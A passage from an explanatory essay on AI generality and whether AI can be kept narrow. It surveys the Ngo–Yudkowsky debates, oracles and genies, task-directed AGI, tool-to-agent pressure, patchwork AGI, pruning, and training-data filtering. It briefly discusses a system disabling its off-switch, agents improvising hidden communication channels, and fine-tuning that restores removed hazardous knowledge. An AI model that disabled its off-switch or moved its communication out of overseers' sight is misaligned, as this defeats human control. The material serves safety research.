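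This can reverse a judgement based on how even the scores are. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give the example of two agents that each average 0.625 on six tasks. The first gets something right in every task, and its scores have a variance of only 0.016. The second fails two tasks completely, and its variance is 0.203. The first looks broader by this measure, but sorting the individual questions by difficulty and subject shows that the second is more general, because it solves the easy questions consistently and fails mostly on the hard ones. The first fails at every level of difficulty, and it fails every question in one subject.

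METR's results can be read the same way, with human time as the measure of difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A fully general system would have had a sharper boundary, succeeding on nearly every task shorter than its horizon. Either GPT-5 lacked abilities that some of these tasks required, or human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for a model.

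The metric's main weakness is the choice between those explanations, because someone has to decide what counts as difficult. If driving counts as easy because most adults can do it, a system that can prove theorems but can't drive gets a lower generality score. If difficulty depends on how much computation a task requires, the same system's score might fall much less. Like other measures of generality, the metric also depends on the choice of tasks. On one set of exercises, simple learning programs scored as more general than people.

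Yudkowsky makes a related objection to using g in discussions of AI. He argues that Spearman's g describes differences among humans, while the question for AI is what separates humans from chimpanzees. Similarly, someone trying to build the first flying machine should ask how birds stay up at all, not why some pigeons fly faster than others. He accepts that g is some evidence for general intelligence, since people probably wouldn't differ in g if general intelligence didn't exist, but he considers the comparison between species much stronger evidence.

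The objection is weaker for language models, because they differ from one another far more than people do. Scores on Epoch's index run from about 54 for a small chatbot of April 2023 to more than 162 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. A general factor across that range could reflect the arrival of new abilities as well as small differences among systems that already have them. But the passage of time also inflates correlations most across that range, so a general factor is hardest to interpret in the samples that come closest to Yudkowsky's comparison.

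## Judging how near one ability lies to another

A correlation between two abilities shows that systems with one tend to have the other, but not how much work it would take to add the second ability to a system that has only the first. Suppose a developer wants an AI that can design medicines but can't manipulate people. If a little extra training would teach it to manipulate, it might pick up that skill by accident, or a customer might add it. If the two skills have almost nothing in common, the developer can easily leave manipulation out.

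This extra work is a kind of distance between abilities, and it can depend on the direction. Anyone who can reason about most subjects learns noughts and crosses in a few minutes, but a program that plays noughts and crosses is little help in building a general reasoner. Yudkowsky suspects that many arguments about whether AI can safely stay narrow are really disagreements about these distances.

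### Two extreme cases

An Arbital article starts with a deliberately silly plan for safe AI, which is to build one that knows how to do good things but not bad things. It compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. An imaginary sceptic insists that the two skills are separate, because red and blue cars look different and never meet exactly the same situations. But nobody knows in advance which roads a blue car will travel on, so a system that can drive any blue car must cope with a wide range of surfaces and traffic, and red cars meet the same range. Its makers would have to add something to stop it from understanding red cars, and if that part failed, the system would drive red cars too.

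Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the same example, with the colours reversed, in an online conversation in September 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that someone might train a system to refuse to drive blue cars. But he thought no system could drive red cars very well and yet lack the basic ability to drive blue ones merely because nobody had trained it on them.

A program can play noughts and crosses by searching every possible game, so it would be the opposite mistake to think that it needs some deep algorithm that could do anything a human can. Some people made similar predictions about Go, a far harder game, and AlphaGo proved them wrong.

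Serious proposals fall between these extremes. Arbital lists four:

- An AI that only makes predictions needs far fewer abilities than one that acts, so turning it into an agent would take a lot of work.
- An AI that only writes plans for people to carry out isn't a close neighbour of a very dangerous agent.
- Superhuman AI designed to assist people, with a human always involved, wouldn't immediately lead to superintelligences that work alone.
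- An AI could be a superb engineer at a given moment and still be poor at modelling human psychology.

The last claim is the easiest to accept because it concerns only a system's knowledge at one moment, and it could be true even of a general learner that hasn't yet studied people. The second claim is harder to defend. In a comment on a write-up by Ngo, Yudkowsky pointed out that a planner becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its output to a motor, so the two can hardly differ much in their reasoning.

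### The argument from chimpanzees

Driving a red car is obviously similar to driving a blue one. To argue that less similar abilities are also close together, Yudkowsky compares humans with chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and human brains are only about three times as large. Yet humans are much better at learning to sail ships, forge metal, prove theorems and launch space probes. Evolution can't have prepared them for each of these separately. If the skills had nothing in common, it would be a remarkable coincidence for one species to be better at all of them. Whatever evolution added to the human brain must therefore help with problems that many domains share.

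People may not notice that different abilities can require solving the same problems. To an ancient Greek, captaining a ship and forging metal seemed quite different, and skill with a spear didn't bring skill with a sword. Someone who knows a little neuroscience might say that all four activities require people to correct their movements as they go, which is thought to be a job of the cerebellum, and to organise small actions into larger plans, which may be a job of the cerebral cortex. Improving these two parts of the brain would improve all four skills. Yudkowsky calls this example hugely oversimplified.

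The argument is good evidence that many human skills are closer together than they look. But it concerns how humans solve problems, and a machine may solve one in a way that is useless for anything else, as AlphaGo did. The argument also doesn't show whether evolution made one crucial change or fifty. If there were fifty, a machine might have most of them and still be a long way from the rest.

Yudkowsky adds that people tend to underestimate what abilities have in common, because they can see surface differences but don't know the machinery underneath. Learning about the cerebellum made the Greek trades look more alike, and learning more about intelligence should do the same for other abilities. He concludes that people should already assume abilities have more in common than they appear to.

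In Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, Ngo replied that ignorance can also make abilities seem closer together than they are, because people who don't know how several abilities work tend to treat them as one thing. Yudkowsky agreed. He said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate parts of the brain that serve them, would be too ready to assume that any creature that can see can also hear. Ignorance is therefore a reason to be less certain about the distances between abilities, but not a clear reason to judge them all shorter.

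Abilities could also be close together without having much in common. If a system could write itself a specialised module for each new skill, programming would be close to every other skill, even if those skills shared no deep method.

### Culture as a rival explanation

Ngo doubts that humans gained a major new way of thinking after their ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, because the two species' brains are very similar and the split was recent by evolutionary standards. He attributes the gap in ability between the two species to humans' larger brains, their small adaptations for learning from others (such as infants' attention to language and habit of mimicry), and the rich culture they grow up in.

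On Ngo's account, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence but don't direct it at skills such as engineering. They faced little selection for technological talent because they had no accumulated technology to build on. AI systems, however, learn from human language and culture from the start of their training. If Ngo is right, the cause of humans' sudden leap in ability won't produce another leap in AI.

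If Ngo's explanation is right, chimpanzees with the human adaptations for cultural learning, raised in a culture as rich as ours, should be able to do a range of paid jobs, mostly manual ones. Nobody can breed such chimpanzees to test this, but a few people have raised ordinary ones in human families. Ngo considers the results for one of them, Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain, since there have been few attempts and researchers probably favour positive findings. He also suggests comparing chimpanzees with feral children instead of ordinary humans, but abuse or earlier disabilities may have affected those children.

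Ngo also applies the idea to an AI trained only to answer questions. He expects that even if it answered them as well as a person, getting it to match people at practical tasks would be more like teaching chimpanzees science than teaching an adult a new subject. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, objected in a comment that predicting the world and influencing it seem to have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Her objection is reasonable, because anyone choosing an action has to predict its effects. Ngo's comparison probably exaggerates the distance between answering questions and doing practical tasks.

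When Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the subject later in 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that culture might have been a threshold in human history, but expected the history of AI to have thresholds of its own. For example, people can run an AI on more and more hardware, while human brains can't be enlarged or joined together. Ngo replied that humans will do whatever AI can't yet do, which should make its effects more gradual, whereas early humans had no other intelligent species to fill their gaps.

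Yudkowsky also says he has a more detailed picture of what current systems lack but won't publish it, because a correct account would help people build AGI. This may be a sensible precaution, but it means nobody else can check what may be the most important part of his argument.

The cultural explanation still involves a central ability, since an animal that can learn almost anything its neighbours know already has a very general one. But it changes which abilities we should expect to be close together. A system that learns mainly from people's knowledge should acquire a well-documented skill easily and have much more trouble with one that nobody has developed. This is only partly reassuring, because people have written a great deal about persuasion, deception and breaking into computers.

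### Generality by degrees, or all at once

In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue couldn't play even a simpler board game such as draughts. A variant of the method behind AlphaGo later broke records in chess and also did well at Atari games. This variant still couldn't fetch milk from a shop, but it was more general than Deep Blue's method.

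One explanation of what makes some learning more general compares two people who have moved to a new town. Alice memorises the route from her house to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can go somewhere new, avoid the rush hour or even plan the streets of another town. Beth's knowledge of the map makes these tasks close together for her, while they are far apart for Alice. Both can drive to the same hardware shop, so a test that only checked whether they got there wouldn't tell them apart.

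Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no formal theory of generality and no way to measure the range of challenges a mind can handle. They recommend asking how much a system learns instead of how much it knows, which is close to Chollet's approach.

Ruthenis makes a stronger claim in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), an essay defending the most pessimistic views in the field. He thinks a system either has general intelligence or doesn't. One of his analogies is Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A machine that just falls short of it is fundamentally more limited than one that has it. He argues that humans have a similar property, because with pen and paper they can model any mathematical object, and so in principle anything in the world.

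The analogy shows that some important properties are all or nothing, but not that general intelligence is one of them. Ruthenis himself notes that very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Such a machine can run any program, but somebody has to find the right program first, and people clearly differ by degrees in how well they find solutions.

He allows for a "weak" AGI, in which the general component exists but has little computing power or rarely overrides the system's habits. Its abilities might grow gradually even though the component appeared suddenly. The theory is therefore hard to test from outside, because a weak AGI would behave much like a system with no general component. His most worrying conclusion is that researchers who experimented on a weak AGI would mostly be studying its habits, and their safety methods might fail once the general component took over.

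Ruthenis believed that language models lacked the component. Given a made-up variable name and its value, a model can correctly add 3 to the value, although it has almost certainly never seen the name before. He explains this as filling a blank in a procedure the model already knows, and thinks that models do everything else the same way, with procedures for whole subjects such as philosophy or physics. On this view, they have a huge stock of methods but can't invent a new one. The later scores on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games are some evidence against this account but don't refute it, since a large enough stock might include a procedure for exploring new games.

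### Ability as accumulated content

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in late 2008 about whether a single AI could rapidly improve itself and overtake everyone else. Hanson, an economist, used the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. But these tools didn't make the team vastly more productive, even at improving its own tools, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

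Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If minds are like tools in this respect, ability consists mostly of content, and being good at one thing gives a system few of the small insights it would need for another.

In the 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky said Hanson had also expected that developers would have to train AI separately in many domains, with little carrying over between them. Yudkowsky had replied in 2008 that people design cars although their brains have no area for designing cars. He thinks GPT-3 settled the matter in his favour, because it had a simpler design than he expected and still generalised more widely. This summary of Hanson's position comes from an opponent, but Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that GPT-3 was evidence against that position.

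GPT-3 is better evidence against separate modules than against accumulated content. It had to be trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which contains many of the small insights Hanson had in mind. Neither side had described quite this possibility, a simple learner that absorbs all of those insights. Ngo also saw GPT-3 as evidence against part of Yudkowsky's view, because it could do a range of reasoning tasks without doing much to pursue goals.

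Yudkowsky called GPT-3 a collection of shallow memorised patterns. Ngo thought that a continuous range connects memorising patterns to general intelligence, because a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must eventually find the abstract rules behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, but doubted that models built like GPT-3 could get far enough along this range to match human depth.

### The case for specialists

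Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea of AGI, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans aren't general and only seem so because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can run a program that easily beats him. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

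Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had already replied in December 2025 that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argues that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that humans never have unlimited time or memory, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

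That answer works against the claim about unlimited resources, but it is barely relevant to how humans differ from other animals. Humans wrote the program that beats Carlsen, a task no chimpanzee could have done.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialists should outperform generalists because resources are limited. A system that divides its resources among many tasks has less for each, so they expect an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry to be worse at predicting protein structures than a specialist such as AlphaFold. They support this with the no free lunch theorems. How strong the argument is depends on how much the tasks have in common.

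Suppose ten tasks each require 10 units of training. If the tasks have nothing in common, one system needs 100 units to learn them all, the same total as ten specialists. If 8 of the 10 units are the same for every task, one system needs only 8 + 10 × 2 = 28 units, while ten specialists trained separately still need 100. Once the system has learned its first task, each new one takes 2 units instead of 10.

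Real tasks can also interfere with one another. Goldfeder and colleagues mention "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a model worse at another because both compete for the same parameters. Some large models reduce the problem by sending each query to a specialised part of the network. They count this in favour of specialisation, which is fair as a point about efficiency. But the whole model still has every ability its parts have, so it isn't narrow in the sense that matters for safety.

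One proposal would replace AGI with a goal called superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system would meet this goal if it could adapt to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks they can't do. It would be judged by how quickly it learns new skills. Such a system would be very general by Arbital's definition. The proposal recommends specialised skills, but its goal is a system that can move quickly from any one of them to the next, which is what someone hoping for safe narrow AI would want to avoid.

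### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to placing minds on any single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. But they consider any single score for general intelligence arbitrary, because there is no natural way to weight different goals and environments. They want to drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, because every mind is narrow in some ways and general in others.

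Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human patterns of ability "familiar intelligence" and those of AI "strange intelligence". One of their examples is an image classifier, which may recognise thousands of objects and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle after a change to the picture that no person would notice. They cite experiments suggesting that the classifier responds consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the classifier understands nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them with optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that humans lack intelligence.

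People's sense of how close two abilities are may mislead them about machines. An adult who can discuss philosophy can nearly always count the letters in a word, so the second skill seems to come with the first. In a machine, the two may be largely unrelated. A system that fails absurdly at one task may still be capable at others, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it has the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people.

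Their case against a single scale relies partly on the claim that different intellectual skills are only weakly correlated. The general factor among language models is evidence against this, at least for the skills that benchmarks test. But their practical advice doesn't depend on that claim, because a system's abilities can be strongly correlated and still very uneven. Having many dimensions also doesn't mean that abilities are far apart. Describing a mind might take a thousand numbers, and training it on one skill might still change hundreds of them.

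### What Go and mathematics have shown

Experts have often judged these distances badly. Many expected Go to require much deeper thought than chess, and were surprised when a program without general intelligence mastered it. For years, the available methods could not handle the rarest road conditions, although driving had looked like a natural task for machine learning. In the later exchange with Ngo, Yudkowsky thought that people in 2014 would have named self-driving cars, not Go, as the next big surprise.

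The distance between two skills also depends on whether one is comparing trained systems or training methods. AlphaGo couldn't play chess, but its method could produce an excellent chess player after modest redesign and retraining. A developer releasing AlphaGo didn't need to worry that it might start playing chess, but someone forecasting what AI would do next had good reason to look at the method.

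Mathematics seemed likely to follow the same course as Go. In 2021, Ngo predicted that machines could do it "shallowly", without much general intelligence, though they would need new techniques. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, though perhaps not as shallow as Go. He could imagine a system proving a difficult theorem by combining a vast memory for proof patterns with a very long search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do.

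Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, at first seemed to support this. In 2024, Google DeepMind's mathematics systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some solutions.

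A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI passed the specialist systems, each scoring 35 points, enough for gold. The language models read the problems in ordinary language and wrote their proofs within the contest's time limits.

This result is evidence against the view that specialists always win, but it wasn't a controlled comparison. The problems, methods and computing power all differed between the two years. Google had also given its language model extra mathematical training, so the winner was a general system prepared for this kind of test. The result shows that a broad system can reach a very high standard in one demanding domain, though a specialist with the same resources might have done as well or better.

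It also doesn't refute Ngo's prediction, since a task that general systems can do may not require generality. The 2024 result is more relevant because it came from systems that could do little except mathematics. Those systems were evidence that mathematical skill can exist without most other abilities.

Success in mathematics may also be weak evidence of ability in science. In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed three ways in which science is harder to keep separate from other abilities. People have to understand and judge a scientific result, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Forming hypotheses about the real world requires a model of it. Designing an experiment requires planning actions for their consequences. Ngo thought that a system could have these abilities to only a limited degree. For example, it might lose track of its purpose after a week because nobody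 had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky replied that such limits can be unreliable, and mentioned a language model that could handle passages about ten times longer than those it was trained on.

In the later exchange, Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has no means of inventing the new concepts that molecular nanotechnology would require. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems. If he is right, narrow systems and the people directing them might together reach a dangerous ability that none of the systems is close to by itself.

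The distance that matters most for alignment is how much further training an AI trained only on mathematics would need before it could model its operators. The Olympiad results don't measure this, but they do affect what developers are likely to build. A company that wants an AI mathematician can now start from a general language model, which has already been trained on a great deal of text about people, computers and AI systems like itself. Such a model would not have to learn about these subjects starting from mathematics alone, which might take a lot of further training.

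## Building a system that stays narrow, and telling that it has

A company that starts from a general language model but only wants it to design medicines has to limit the system. It can limit the system's knowledge, actions, or goals. For example, it could leave human psychology out of the training data, allow the system to output only chemical formulas, or assign it one disease at a time with a fixed budget.

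These limits fail in different ways. A limit on knowledge fails if the system later learns what its developers left out. A system that can only output formulas might already know how to manipulate people, and could do so once somebody gave it an email account. A system with a modest goal keeps all its knowledge and tools, so its safety depends on whether its developers specified the goal correctly. Only the limit on knowledge makes a system narrow in the usual sense.

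### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts powerful AIs into four "castes": oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the book, covers the first three in detail and leaves tools for the following week.

| Caste | What it does | What people limit |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Only answers questions | Its actions |
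| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for another | Its goals |
| Sovereign | Acts independently, possibly for very long-term goals | Neither |
| Tool | Works out a result and displays it, without pursuing a goal of its own | Its actions and goals |

A system's caste doesn't depend on how broad its abilities are. Bostrom counts the pocket calculator as a narrow oracle that is already superhuman. One reader of the guide suggested self-driving cars and automated trading systems as present-day sovereigns. A self-driving car is much narrower than a chatbot but acts with much less direction.

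Bostrom argues that the castes could all ultimately achieve the same things, because each could more or less imitate the others. Someone with a good enough oracle could ask it how to build a genie. The difference between genies and sovereigns is also small, since a command such as "keep this company profitable for 50 years" would leave a genie to make almost every decision itself.

In an old argument that the guide quotes, Yudkowsky says that even an oracle needs goals. A powerful oracle has to decide what to learn, which information matters, and which of countless possible answers to give, so it must search for something even if it never acts. People overlook this because telling somebody the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal. The argument shows that answering hard questions requires a powerful search, but not that the search has to aim at changing the outside world.

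A genie could describe its plan before carrying it out, so that its users could stop a bad one. But it would have to summarise the consequences, and if it misunderstood what its users valued, it wouldn't know which details to mention. The preview would help most when the genie suspected that something might bother its users but wasn't sure.

### General in ability, limited in aim

Yudkowsky's version of the genie is a task-directed AGI. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, such a system follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. If somebody told it to paint a car pink, it would paint that car and stop.

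Getting the system to stop is hard. If it maximises the probability that the car is pink, it can always do more to raise that probability. One coat of paint might make success 99% likely, a second coat 99.9%, and an armed guard around the car 99.99%. The task must therefore count as finished once success is likely enough, with no extra reward for making it more likely.

In the off-switch case, the system had a 0.45 chance of finishing its calculation if it left the switch alone, and a 0.9 chance if it disabled it. If the system accepted any plan with at least a 0.4 chance, both plans would be good enough, so it would have no reason to prefer disabling the switch or to avoid doing so. It would also need a way to choose between acceptable plans, such as picking the one that changes the world least. Arbital lists this as an open problem, called low impact.

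Yudkowsky argues that a task-directed AGI might still be easier to make safe than a sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a task. Its developers can limit its abilities, since it needs only enough power for the task. They also don't need to describe everything that people value, only what counts as, say, curing cancer without harming patients. He thinks this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A disadvantage is that its users still control a very powerful system and may be tempted to misuse it.

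Some versions also limit knowledge, such as the "behaviorist genie", which hardly models human minds. Arbital describes a similar puzzle of how to build an AI that never learns what is in your basement, whatever else it learns. This is difficult because a good learner can often infer a missing fact from others.

In the comments, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that people would have to take part in every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He suggested a system that occasionally consults a person and otherwise predicts what the person would say. He argued that it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted badly or if the original genie would have failed too, and that it is easy to predict that people don't want to be killed. Yudkowsky replied that predicting everything people want is plausibly much harder than making a burrito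 with few side effects. Either way, Christiano's system has to model people fairly well, so it could not be a behaviorist genie.

Arbital also warns that a limited AGI may have a capability overhang, meaning abilities that suddenly become available if its limits break or someone removes them. This is the main drawback of limiting a system's goals or actions instead of its knowledge. Very tight limits can also make a system less useful. According to Arbital's *Oracle*, people might be able to build the set-theory oracle safely, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world.

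### Broad ability from many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that people can get the benefits of general intelligence without building a general agent. He proposes comprehensive AI services, a large collection of systems that each perform some kind of task, such as translation or engineering design. One of these services develops new ones when people need an ability that the collection lacks.

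In this scheme, the collection of services can do almost anything, although a single service might do only one thing. Drexler separates learning from competence. The process that trains a translator doesn't have to be good at translation, and the finished translator doesn't have to keep learning. If tested on the ability to learn new domains, the translator would count as narrow, while the whole collection, including the development service, would count as general.

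Drexler argues that developers can keep a service to its task without limiting its knowledge. A translation system, for example, translates better if it knows about the world. His proposal therefore relies mostly on limiting a service's actions and goals, so a single service could still have a capability overhang.

Drexler also argues that an adviser has no incentive to manipulate its clients if it judges each plan only by how good it would be if the client followed it. Suppose plan A would be worth 100 if followed, but the client has only a 0.3 chance of accepting it. Plan B would be worth 60 and has a 0.9 chance. An adviser that judges plans this way recommends A. One that optimises for results compares 0.3 × 100 = 30 with 0.9 × 60 = 54 and recommends B. It also has an incentive to make its recommendation more persuasive, because that raises the expected result. Drexler acknowledges that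 competition may still favour systems whose messages are harmfully appealing.

He also says that such services would bring many risks. They could help bad actors or make it easier to build a dangerous agent. His argument shows that a general agent may be unnecessary, but not that nobody will build one.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished tools from agents by what they do after calculating which action would best serve some aim. A tool displays the result, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, but the driver is free to ignore it. Karnofsky expected an AGI used as a tool to be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

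*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, argues that such tools will lose out to agents, partly because human involvement slows them down. If people account for a share h of the time a process takes, speeding up the machine can make the whole process at most 1/h times faster. For example, if a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, speeding up the program can at most double the speed of those decisions, so a firm that removed the supervisor would have a large advantage.

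People may also stop being useful as supervisors. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. By around 2007, games were increasingly decided by the humans' mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and when to consult a database should give better answers than one that can't. Gwern offers a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, because it can choose only to report its answer. But the proof assumes that the agent has already learned when not to act, which Gwern accepts may take a lot of data. The proof also leaves out the damage an agent might do while learning.

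*Tools want to become agents* describes another route. Suppose somebody asks a planning tool for the best plan using the resources they have. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone they could hire, so the best plan may be to let the tool act for them. They can refuse, but the better the tool is, the more they give up by refusing.

So far, events have supported Gwern on this point. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell agents based on the kind of model that people first used as a chatbot. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to ordinary business sense, since users want such systems. Drexler's narrower claim, that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI, could still be true. A firm loses a lot by approving every trade by hand but very little by taking a day to decide whether to enter a new market.

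### Groups of narrow agents

A group of systems might be general even if each one stayed narrow. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI. They call this a patchwork AGI. Like Drexler, they expect specialists to be common because the best general models are too expensive for most tasks. But Drexler mostly describes services that people develop and direct, while Tomašev and colleagues worry about a general system that nobody planned.

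Their example is producing a financial report. One agent divides up the work, a second searches for company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can do something that none of the agents could do alone, but a patchwork AGI would have to gain abilities this way across most kinds of work.

The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a better program for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a group that included people as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired humans only for small specialist jobs.

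They suggest watching for it by tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents exchange unusually large amounts of information. This requires seeing the agents' communication, which is hard if they improvise their own channels, as agents did in the Hugging Face attack. That attack is only weak evidence for a patchwork of specialists, because the agents were all copies of two broadly capable models.

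Tomašev and colleagues propose having agents trade in a controlled market, where each registers a role, such as data analyst, that determines what it may access. Firewalls would stop an agent that runs code from directly calling one that retrieves data, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt activity if it rose suddenly. They suggest that regulating visible transactions may be easier than understanding a single opaque mind. But they admit that the agents are economically useful only if they can affect the outside world, and that every channel for doing so could leak.

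### Can a network learn a narrow skill alone?

Limits on actions and goals would matter less if developers could build systems without dangerous abilities. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tests whether a network needs broad training to learn a narrow skill, which would be one obstacle to building such systems.

They used an artificial task based on parity. The parity of a set of binary digits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each example had 64 digits, and there were four simple tasks, each of which was to find the parity of a different set of 4 digits. The network had to discover which digits belonged to which task. Four extra digits showed which tasks were switched on. When all four tasks were on, the network had to find the parity of all 16 relevant digits.

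This composite task is easy for a network that has learned the simple ones. If the answers to the simple tasks are 1, 0, 1 and 1, three of the four sets have odd parity, so the answer for all 16 digits is 1. A network that hasn't learned the simple tasks has a much harder search. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 digits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16, and a nearly correct choice does no better than a random guess.

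Of 40 networks trained on all five tasks, 27 learned the composite task within two billion examples, most of them within 200 million. None of the 40 networks trained only on the composite task learned it within two billion. The successful networks probably worked out the simple parities in one layer and combined them in the next. Networks with only one hidden layer learned much more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded, which supports this explanation.

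The result shows that broad training can be the only practical way to produce a narrow skill. But the broad training here covered five closely related tasks, which is very different from training on most of human writing. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived, and point out that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a huge collection of text. The experiment is a reason to look for a skill's prerequisites, some of which may themselves be harmless.

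### Cutting one skill out of a broad network

If a skill requires broad training, a developer could train a general network and then remove everything except that skill. Michaud and colleagues tried this by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the network's error on the wanted skill, then deleted the neurons with the smallest effect first.

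Researchers started with networks that had learned two composite parity skills. They pruned each network as much as they could while keeping one skill, but a little further training often partly restored the other. The two skills shared neurons, to a degree that varied between networks.

Adding a penalty during further training on the wanted skill worked better. The penalty was

R = Σ √(Σ θ²)

where the inner sum adds the squares of all the weights θ belonging to one neuron, and the outer sum covers all the neurons. This encourages training to shrink whole neurons to nothing instead of making every weight slightly smaller. The researchers could then prune more heavily, and they couldn't restore the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

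They also tried to turn Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, into a specialist in the programming language Python. Pruning it and then training it further on Python took less data than training a new model of the same size, or training one to imitate a larger model. But after enough further training, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least relevant to Python, so their method had apparently not found a separate group of Python neurons.

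The researchers didn't test what else the pruned Python model could do. They showed that a developer can shrink a general model and keep it good at Python, but not that the result is narrow. They note that a more sophisticated pruning method might separate skills better. More fundamentally, it's unclear whether a model's generality comes from many separate mechanisms or from a single general algorithm. A developer could in principle transfer only the wanted mechanisms if they are separate, but a strong specialist may be hard to extract from a single algorithm.

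### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Another approach is to prevent a model from learning something in the first place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on biology related to biological weapons, using fairly harmless facts as a proxy for dangerous ones. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

A program first searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms. Documents with at least two of these terms went through a small classifier, and those it flagged were removed. Running the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from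 scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge. They did no better than chance on the excluded subject when they had to judge each possible answer separately. The researchers then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models (training them further) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

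In circuit breaking, by contrast, developers train a finished model to scramble its internal processing of a dangerous subject. This worked well at first but soon failed under fine-tuning, even on unrelated encyclopedia articles. The model seems to have kept the knowledge in a suppressed form, whereas the filtered models had never acquired it.

However, the filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing it. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and access to the passage. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore behave much like an unfiltered one.

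When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, filtering is poorly suited to preventing strategic awareness. A developer could remove every document about AI operators and off-switches, but a user could supply the missing fact in one sentence, and the results with passages suggest that the model could use it.

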